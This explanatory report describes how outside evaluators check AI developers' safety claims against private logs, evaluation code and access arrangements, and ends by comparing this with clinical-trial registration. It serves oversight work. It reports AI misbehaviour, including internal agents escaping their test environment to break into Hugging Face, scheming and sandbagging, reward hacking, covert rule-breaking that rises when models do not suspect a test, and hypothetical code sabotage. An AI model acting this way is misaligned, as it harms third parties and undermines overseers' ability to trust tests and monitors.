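# How outside evaluators check AI developers' safety claims against private logs and evaluation code

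## What outside evaluators check, and the private records they need

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish a summary of the results. They check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or deceive the people who supervise it. External evaluators are outside people or organisations that run such tests themselves or examine the company's records of them. Much of their work is comparing the developer's stated safety goal (what it has publicly said it will test for, how, and what it will do with the results) with material the public cannot see.

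Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed a simulated cyberattack in all 50 attempts. Without the transcripts, a reader cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the test software crashed at step two. Without the code, nobody outside the company knows what counted as a failure. The developer may also have left out, perhaps for a good reason, another 50 runs in which the model had better tools or more time and succeeded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits, notes that outsiders can rarely learn from public information the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

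### The logs

A log is any stored record of what a model did or of what someone did to it. Developers keep several kinds, and an evaluator who has one kind can easily lack the one needed to check a particular claim.

An evaluator can use user conversations from the released product to see how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, and whether a filter the developer advertises stops the requests it should. These conversations don't cover models that the company runs only for its own staff.

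For those, the evaluator needs internal agent transcripts. An agent is a model working on a task with many steps, such as writing and running software. The transcript lists each command, the computer's output and often the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says evaluators need these transcripts because some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while the company is using it internally, often long before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this.

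Three outside researchers, two of them from the nonprofit METR, spent six days on site investigating that break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators who have six days and a very large log may not read most of it themselves.

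Training rollouts are the model's recorded attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success. An evaluator reading them may find when a model learned to cheat, or that the developer trained on questions from a test whose score it later published. Rollouts are also useful after an incident. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's incident investigations include reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

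Evaluation runs are the transcripts and scores of safety tests. OpenAI gives its own account of two uses of them in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could manage, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It then shared the evaluation runs and details of the method with outside assessors over several weeks. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had turned down the rest. For GPT-5, some testers could read the model's chain of thought, which let them identify cases of scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) that they might have missed from the final answers alone.

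Monitoring alerts are flags that automated systems raise when a model does something suspicious, ideally with a note of how staff responded. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under agreements made in November 2026, Apollo Research will see both flagged behaviours and intervention records at OpenAI. An alert log cannot contain what the monitor missed, so an evaluator also needs a sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate the miss rate.

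Brundage and colleagues list many other records, including board minutes, approval emails and accounts of computing use. An evaluator who compares the computing time a company declared with the time its machines logged may find a training run that the company had not mentioned.

### Evaluation code

Evaluation code consists of the programs, prompts, questions and scoring rules that turn a model's behaviour or logs into a result. It includes the tasks and their answer key, the instructions and tools that the model receives, the limits on time and attempts, the grader (sometimes another model), and the script that drops faulty runs and averages the rest. Changing any of these can change the published number.

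A model with safety training may refuse to answer a question about pathogens that it could answer correctly. If a grader counts the refusal as a wrong answer, the score will understate what a malicious user could get from the model by bypassing the safety training. For this reason, OpenAI gave outside biology and cybersecurity testers versions of its models both with and without the safeguards.

Evaluators have to read the run logs alongside the code, because the code alone doesn't show what happened during a particular evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have encountered bugs that appear only hours into a run, models that the company updated halfway through an evaluation, and weaker versions that the company substituted without notice when its servers were busy.

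### Where developers state their goals

Companies make their broadest promises in safety frameworks, standing policies that state which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Under such a framework, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, test results determine a model's risk level, and the company holds back a model that is too risky until it has sufficient safeguards.

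A system card is narrower, accompanying a particular model and describing the tests that the developer ran on it. The card for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, for example, was the first the company issued under version 2 of its framework. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor verifies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, and a risk report is a published document of this kind.

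Developers can change their safety commitments, so an evaluator checking whether a developer kept its word must first decide which version counts. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and Obsolete objected that the promised definition was missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete responded that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign" tests, which the new policy lacked.

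### The parties and their reasons for secrecy

The developer holds almost all of this material. Those who ask to see it include research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test unreleased models by agreement with the companies. Regulators and prosecutors, unlike these groups, can enforce the law; California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues propose leaving most auditing to private bodies under public supervision because, they argue, governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. Several contributors to that proposal work for organisations that would do the auditing.

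Access to conversation logs also affects the users whose words they contain. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, notes that testing for discriminatory lending advice might require personal data about loan applicants. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, but the arrangement keeps all customer data off limits. This protects customers, but it also means METR cannot read what they wrote to check a claim about how Claude treats them.

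Trade secrets cause more friction. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said the trouble arises over information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, a rival could copy the details of how a company trains a model, but an evaluator may need them to explain why the model misbehaves. Anthropic also withholds the architecture of its models from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the same evaluators may work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it.

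Security is a separate concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information that malicious actors could use. This might include a full account of a biological weapons test, which is partly a set of instructions, or a list of what the monitors miss, which would help an attacker. Evaluators can also have security breaches. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its public systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

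Evaluators also need to keep their tests private, because if a developer trains a model on the questions, later scores will reflect memorized answers. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data, while OpenAI says it offers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it does not store what the tester sends. Evaluators therefore prefer not to show their code to developers, who are reluctant to let code they haven't seen run on their private logs.

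All these reasons are real, but a company can also cite any of them to hide something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues think legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining how little developers report about outside testing.

### Three questions about a stated goal

An evaluator with these records can check whether the developer ran the test it promised, whether it ran it well enough to find the danger, and whether the result affected the decision that followed.

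Whether the promised test took place is mostly a matter of fact. Brundage and colleagues call confirming a specific claim verification, and distinguish it from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. The evaluator needs dated run logs, the code, and evidence of which version of the model was tested. The version matters because training continues while the testers work. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates. Results from the early checkpoints alone would not have shown what later training added.

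A company can run the test it promised and still learn little because the test was too weak. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on this problem. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal evaluations and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the intended task). Competent evaluators could disagree about the same transcripts, and the judgment is harder when a model detects that it is being tested, because it may then behave well only during the test.

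Test logs are least helpful for establishing whether the result affected the decision, because that evidence is in emails, minutes and people's memories. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic goes further and expects evaluators inside the company to follow decisions as staff make them. Even then, motives will remain unclear. A firm that delays a release after a bad result may have had a commercial reason, and one that goes ahead may have weighed the result honestly and judged it minor.

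None of this establishes that the model is safe. A developer could do well on all three counts and still release a dangerous model because nobody had thought of the right test. As Brundage and colleagues note, the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. A company that skipped every promised test might also happen to release a harmless model. The narrower questions are worth asking because records can partly answer them, but the answers are only as useful as the promise being checked. If a company promised only that it "thought about safety", verifying that is of little use.

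### From informal pilots to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators had little access in 2024. METR, under its earlier name ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but by the spring of 2024 it appeared to have had no special access to an unreleased model since. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early work as informal pilots and repeats the caveat that a reliable judgment of GPT-4 would have required the final version of the model and the freedom to fine-tune it (train it further). Google DeepMind let outside groups query a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the safety filters off if they wished, but these groups saw the model's answers and none of the company's records. A few evaluators got more access in 2025, including for the reviews of gpt-oss and of Anthropic's pilot risk report, but by Brundage and colleagues'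 count, most still had only public access that December. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers supplied their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, and private information on how they used and monitored AI themselves. The Hugging Face break-in happened that July, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, included four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described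 the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but he welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought their investigations valuable.

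## Turning a stated safety goal into claims and records

Before asking for records, an evaluator has to work out what evidence would show that the developer failed to do what it said. Most stated goals contain several claims, and a company can live up to some but not others. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside assessments around such claims, which the assessors try to verify or falsify.

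A hypothetical company has published this goal: "Before internal use we test each model for sabotage of code, and hold it back if it sabotages more than 1% of test runs." Sabotage here means deliberately damaging the software the model is working on, for example by planting a security hole or disabling a check.

### Five claims in one sentence

The invented goal is more precise than most real ones. It still contains five claims that can fail separately:

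1. The company tested every model that it used internally.
2. It finished testing each model before anyone used it.
3. The test could detect sabotage of code.
4. The company counted the sabotaged runs correctly.
5. It held back every model that sabotaged more than 1% of its runs.

To check that the company tested every model, an evaluator needs a list of models in use from a source other than the testing team, such as server logs. A single model that appears in those logs but has no test runs disproves the claim, provided everyone agrees on what "model" means. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and staff may start using one of them months before the final version exists. If the goal covers only final versions, the company could use an untested checkpoint for those months and still meet the goal.

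The evaluator compares dates to check whether testing came before employees used the model. The claim fails if the access log records an employee using the model on Tuesday and the last test run finished on Thursday. The evaluator also has to check that the version identifiers match, in case training continued after the test.

The evaluator has to read the evaluation code and a sample of transcripts to check whether the test could detect sabotage, because no single log entry can show this. The evaluator might also plant known acts of sabotage in some of the transcripts to see how many the grader catches. The claim fails if the grader misses too many, or if the tasks gave the model no real chance to sabotage anything. The evaluator and the developer should agree on how many misses are too many before they see the results.

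To check the count, the evaluator needs every run, including those that the company discarded, and the reason for discarding each. The claim fails if a recount gives a rate above 1% for a model that the company passed. Even with a correct count, a model can pass when its underlying rate is above 1%. If a model sabotages 2% of its work on average and the company tests it 100 times, there is about a 40% chance that it sabotages at most one run and passes. The company would still have kept its promise, which concerned only the test runs. To claim with 95% confidence that the model's underlying rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 runs with no sabotage.

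The claim about holding models back fails if anyone other than the testers used a model after it scored, say, 1.4%. The evidence is in access permissions, usage logs and the record of the decision. But the goal includes no condition for ending the hold, so staff could retrain the model until it scored 0.9% on the same test, which might teach it only to pass that test. And if no model has ever scored above 1%, the evaluator can report only that the company has not yet had to keep this part of its promise.

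Three of the five claims concern the company's conduct: that it tested every model, did so in time and held back any that failed. The count concerns the model's behaviour, and the claim about detection concerns the quality of the company's test. None of the five is a claim that the model won't sabotage real work.

Companies bring in outsiders for several purposes, only some of which involve checking claims like these. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three functions. In confirmation, assessors examine whether the developer's own tests met its internal requirements and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In robustness assessments, they apply their own methods to the model. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

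Confirmation is the function closest to checking a stated goal, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of doing it. Assessors can replicate a test, which requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. They can review the method without running anything, but they will miss errors that appear only during a run. Or they can review the whole chain of reasoning from the results to the decision. For the invented company, replication would help check the count, and a review of the method would help check the claim about detection. All three start from tests the company ran, so they are unlikely to reveal a model it never tested.

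### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo Research has drawn up a real list of this kind. Its subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

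- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity to subvert.
- No model attempted subversion during internal use.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will examine all four areas during four months at OpenAI.

The claim about training would fail if an evaluator found a task in which the model earned more reward by switching off a safety check than by leaving it on. Apollo Research lists the material for such a review: intermediate checkpoints, training rollouts, the tasks and reward signals, the example answers used in fine-tuning, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Finding one such task is stronger evidence than finding none in a sample of rollouts, because the unread rollouts may contain one.

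The claim about tests fails if evaluators can get the model to attempt subversion under realistic conditions. The claim about internal use fails if evaluators confirm one attempt, though the parties must first define an attempt. They would have to decide, for example, whether the agents that escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face were subverting OpenAI's controls or doing an assigned task by forbidden means. OpenAI's list of materials for the first stage, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes monitoring systems and flagged behaviours but does not mention the unflagged transcripts that evaluators would also need.

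The wording of the last claim changed between October and November, from Apollo's statement that subversive reasoning "would be detected" to OpenAI's that it "would be detectable". A model's reasoning is detectable if someone who read it would understand what the model was planning. To detect it, the company also needs a monitor that covers that use of the model and raises an alert, and someone who responds. The difference may be accidental, since OpenAI also says in its introduction to the pilot that Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. An evaluator would still want to know which version to test, because a readable chain of thought that nobody monitors satisfies only the weaker one.

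The claim about tests concerns the model. The claim about training concerns what the company rewarded, regardless of what it intended. The claim about internal use concerns what models did, though the evidence depends on how well the company kept its logs. Detection depends on both the model's reasoning and the company's monitoring. None of these four claims covers the invented company's promise to hold a model back. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of the whole OpenAI programme, saying that none of its assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission fits OpenAI's 2025 definition of third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. But as Apollo Research has argued, many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment,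 as on the model.

### Goals that resist checking

If the invented company had written that it "works to address the risk of sabotage", an evaluator could not refute the claim from any record, because a single meeting on the subject would make it true. If it had promised to test each model and "take the results into account", an evaluator could confirm that the tests were run but could not call any decision a breach, because the promise sets no threshold. If it had promised to introduce a sabotage test without giving a date, an evaluator could never show that the test was late.

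An undefined standard, such as the "employee-like access" Altman promised at OpenAI, causes similar trouble. When the programme began, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Von Arx has the stronger case on any ordinary reading of "employee", but there would be little to dispute if Altman had named the systems evaluators could open.

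A precise goal can also change. Anthropic's own page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), says version 3.0 of this safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026 and describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built around published roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

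An evaluator therefore has to judge a decision made on 20 February 2026 against the old pledge and one made on 1 March against the new text. The new condition is also harder to check. Under the old pledge, the evaluator had to establish whether the safeguards were adequate, which is difficult but depends on material inside Anthropic. Now the evaluator must also establish whether Anthropic had a significant lead, and the best evidence for that is in its competitors' private records. Anthropic's own files could show at most what its executives believed about the company's position.

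A company may have good reasons to change its policy, and changing it openly doesn't break it. The danger is a change made to fit a result. Suppose the invented company's model scores 1.3% on Monday, the company raises its threshold to 2% on Wednesday, and staff start using the model on Friday. Anyone who reads only Friday's policy will conclude that the company complied. An evaluator with dated copies of every version can report that the model failed under the rule in force when the company tested it, and can ask who proposed the change and whether they had seen the score.

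### Two ways of grading access

Once the claims are clear, the evaluator and the company must agree on how much access is enough. Two proposals from January 2026 define graded levels, but of different things.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what access that requires in practice. Under the Code, appropriate may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and the paper proposes an access level to match each.

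At AL1, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information about the model. They can send it questions and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues think this may be suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. At AL2, evaluators have grey-box access and substantial information about the model. This access includes a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. AL2 is meant for releases with a significant jump in capability. At AL3, evaluators have white-box access and comprehensive information, so they can see all the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues would use AL3 for step changes in capability, or where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

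The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier developers generally. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

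The two schemes also treat time differently. Charnock and colleagues count the days an evaluator gets with a model, from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues focus more on how long a conclusion stays true, since a change to the model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The invented company promised to test "each model", so even a thorough three-week visit leaves the next model unchecked.

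The information Charnock and colleagues list includes training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add governance records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews, which an evaluator would need in order to learn whether the company held a model back. An evaluator with AL3 access could know the model's internals thoroughly without knowing whether staff were already using it.

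Only the assurance levels rate how well an evaluation resists deception by the company. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that stable access to the same model lets outsiders repeat a test, which prevents a developer from showing them only its best runs. That protects the count, but a company could still leave an untested model off its list. Because AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, evaluators today are much better able to detect carelessness than determined concealment.

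A single scale of access levels also hides how uneven real access can be. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had more information than most AL1 evaluators but less access to the model. They had plenty of internal material, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they could not query the main model involved and had to keep to seven agreed questions.

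### Why Apollo wants to see inside the model

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that reading a model's answers is no longer enough to test for deception, because recent models often recognise that they are being tested. Sometimes this shows in the chain of thought. The system cards for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others, report models speculating that they were in a test.

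The best evidence that reasoning about being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3. They edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An evaluator who can only send questions and read answers couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning midway.

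An effect of that size could put the invented company's model above the 1% threshold. If the model sabotaged 0.7% of test runs and the rate rose in the same proportion once it stopped suspecting a test, the true rate would be about 1.3%. There is no reason to expect exactly that ratio from another model or another kind of misbehaviour, but the o3 result is a reason to doubt that a score just under 1% reflects the true rate.

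Reading the chain of thought reveals a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes it down. Anthropic used probes on its Mythos Preview model. These are small programs that look for patterns in activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Apollo Research reports that the probes found signs of unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Using a different technique, which translates activations into ordinary language, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time in a model that never mentioned a test. These figures depend on the accuracy of the tools, since nobody has an independent record of what a model has recognised. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in two models and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the patterns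 affect how the models behave.

Apollo therefore asks for the raw chain of thought, the activations, the right to fine-tune, and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it wants them to have any access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo would itself use this access, and it wrote the piece with AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. Its argument therefore deserves close scrutiny, though the o3 experiment supports it well.

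The request also conflicts with the January access levels. Charnock and colleagues place the ability to fine-tune at AL3, the "more innovative" level, while Apollo considers it part of the minimum for state-of-the-art tests of deception. Companies therefore have two conflicting answers, published four months apart, about what the Code expects of them.

### Trading access for data and computing power

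In a paper published in November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho ask whether an auditor who can't see inside a model might make up for it in other ways. They vary three resources together: access to the model's internals, data (how many queries the auditor can make) and compute (the size of the auditor's analysis program). The program, which they call a probe, is a small neural network trained to carry out the audit.

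For each combination of resources, *r*, they try a range of probe designs and record the best score, *P(r)*. They then draw lines connecting combinations with equal scores, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade depth of access for number of queries, or the reverse. If a line runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the score.

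They applied this to three tasks. In the first, they used the probe to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small models they had trained. Data and compute improved the estimates more than access did. In the second, they used the probe to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. Access was decisive for this task, and the model's early layers were the most useful. In the third, they used the probe to detect lies in the replies of four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while data and compute helped modestly. For kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, more compute helped, but deeper access did not always help.

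Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company and an auditor can negotiate over access. A firm that refuses to reveal its model's internals might offer more queries instead. That could be a good trade for a fairness audit, but it would be a bad one if the auditor suspects that the company is tampering with the answers.

The results support Apollo's case for some access to internals to detect lies, but not the assumption that each further layer is worth having. They come from controlled conditions. The researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor does not, and the models in the first two tasks were tiny. The scores are a lower limit on what auditors could achieve, because a better probe might do more with the same resources.

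The experiments did not include logs or company documents, although Goyal and colleagues say their method could extend to them. Those are the only resources that matter for several of the invented company's claims. For example, an evaluator cannot determine from queries, however many, whether the company tested a model before its staff used it.

### What deeper access costs

Companies first object that deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters will learn how to defeat those filters. Even a grey-box evaluator can infer trade secrets, because the word probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and parts of its design. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack.

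They reply that other industries manage similar risks. A company can let evaluators run certain analyses through a controlled interface without handing over the model's parameters. It can issue accounts that expire, restrict each person to what the job requires, log every file they open, and keep the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. Such summaries should be read with caution, because the AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation were often wrong. Cryptographic tools might eventually allow deep analysis without exposing the model, but Charnock and colleagues say the tools probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome first.

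Refusing access to internals doesn't remove the risk either. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary query access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities and get around its safeguards. The relevant risk for a company is therefore how much the extra access adds, which depends on the controls around it.

The other objection is that evaluations are a burden on the company. Its staff have to build the controls, answer the evaluators' questions and supervise their work, and a long evaluation may delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum adds that full replication takes substantial time and computing power, and that even a careful repeat may not match the original because models vary from run to run. It says assessors usually replicate only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards,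 so that the parties spend less time negotiating, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation.

They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires. That inference is weak because companies volunteered for the limited access they chose to give, which is little evidence about whether they would gain from giving more. A stronger reply is that evaluators can check many claims without the most sensitive access. The invented company, for example, could let an evaluator check most of its promise without revealing any activations.

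The table gives the least access with which an evaluator could make a serious attempt to refute each claim.

| Claim | Record that would test it | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented goal** | | |
| The company tested every model it used | Server logs of models in use, compared with the list of evaluation runs | Internal records; no access to the model |
| It finished testing before use | Dated runs, version identifiers and the first entries in the access log | Internal records with original dates; no access to the model |
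| The test could detect sabotage | Evaluation code, full transcripts and the grader's verdicts | Code and transcripts, and the ability to run the grader on planted examples; activations if the model may recognise the test |
| The company counted correctly | Every run, including discarded ones and the reasons for discarding them | All run records; black-box access if the evaluator repeats the test |
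| It held back models above 1% | Access permissions, usage logs and decision records | Internal records and staff interviews; no access to the model |
| **Apollo's claims at OpenAI** | | |
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Checkpoints, rollouts, training tasks and reward signals | Training records and the ability to query checkpoints |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | The company's results and the evaluator's own tests | Raw chain of thought, reduced safeguards and fine-tuning; activations if the model may recognise the test |
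| No model attempted subversion in internal use | Internal agent transcripts, both flagged and unflagged, and monitoring alerts | The ability to search and sample transcripts, including unflagged ones |
| Subversive reasoning would be detectable | Chains of thought and the monitor's verdicts on planted cases | Raw chain of thought and the ability to run the monitor |

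## Fixing the test protocol before the results are known

An evaluator can have every record needed to check a claim and still be unable to tell whether the company kept its promise. Suppose the invented company's model sabotages code in 4 of 300 test runs, or 1.3%, so the company should hold the model back. But in one of the four runs, the test software crashed just after the model had planted a security hole. Staff discard that run and repeat it, the repeat shows no sabotage, and the score falls to exactly 1.0%, which passes. Discarding crashed runs and keeping them are both reasonable practices, but staff chose between them after seeing which would let them use the model.

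A protocol removes that choice because it is a written plan of the test, fixed before anyone knows the results. It covers the question, data, method, scoring, thresholds and exclusions. Medical researchers have worked under such plans for decades, and there is good evidence on where the plans help and how researchers evade them.

### How medicine binds a clinical trial

A company generally needs two permissions before it enrols anyone in a trial of a new drug. The medicines regulator, which in the US is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the plan and the existing safety data and can block the trial. An ethics committee separately weighs the risk to participants against what researchers could learn from the trial. Both reviews are meant to stop trials that are needlessly dangerous, or that would expose people to risk but are too badly designed to produce useful results.

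The researchers then enter the trial in a public registry. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) explains that the entry is dated and lists every outcome the researchers intend to measure. Once the entry is public, the researchers can't easily hide the trial, because outsiders know that it took place.

Researchers will judge whether the treatment worked by one of the listed measurements, called the primary outcome. A heart trial might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width, each at six months and at a year. If the drug does nothing and the eight measurements are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers who had not named a primary outcome could report that one as the finding.

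Even with a single outcome, the researchers must still decide which patients to leave out, how to count those who drop out, and which statistical test to use. They write these decisions into an analysis plan before they learn who received the drug, so that they cannot try several analyses and keep the one with the most favorable result.

In many large trials, an independent monitoring board looks at the accumulating results, which the investigators can't see. The board can recommend stopping if the treatment is clearly harmful or clearly works, under limits set beforehand. Investigators who watched the results could stop when they happened to look good by chance. Even when stopping early is justified, it limits what a trial can show. The PREVENT trial ended early because the treatment reduced recurrent blood clots, its primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects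 of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, note that a full follow-up might also have shown fewer deaths.

Researchers may amend the plan, but they have to date and explain each change so that readers can see whether it came before or after the results. Under CONSORT, a reporting standard that 585 journals endorse, a trial report may include a changed outcome measure if the researchers declare the change. Finally, a 2007 US law requires researchers to report the results of many trials, to stop companies from publishing only their successes.

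### How well these controls work

Kaplan and Irvin looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by a US government institute. Thirty were published before 2000, none of them registered in advance, and 17 of those (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The other 25 were published from 2000 onwards, all registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

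Other changes around 2000 might also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison drugs, because the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which would leave a new treatment less to add, and the funder had also become more involved in designing trials. They say their study does not establish that registration caused the drop. Their most persuasive evidence that it did is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their outcome afterwards, about half of the registered trials could have claimed success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

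Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt, which could explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

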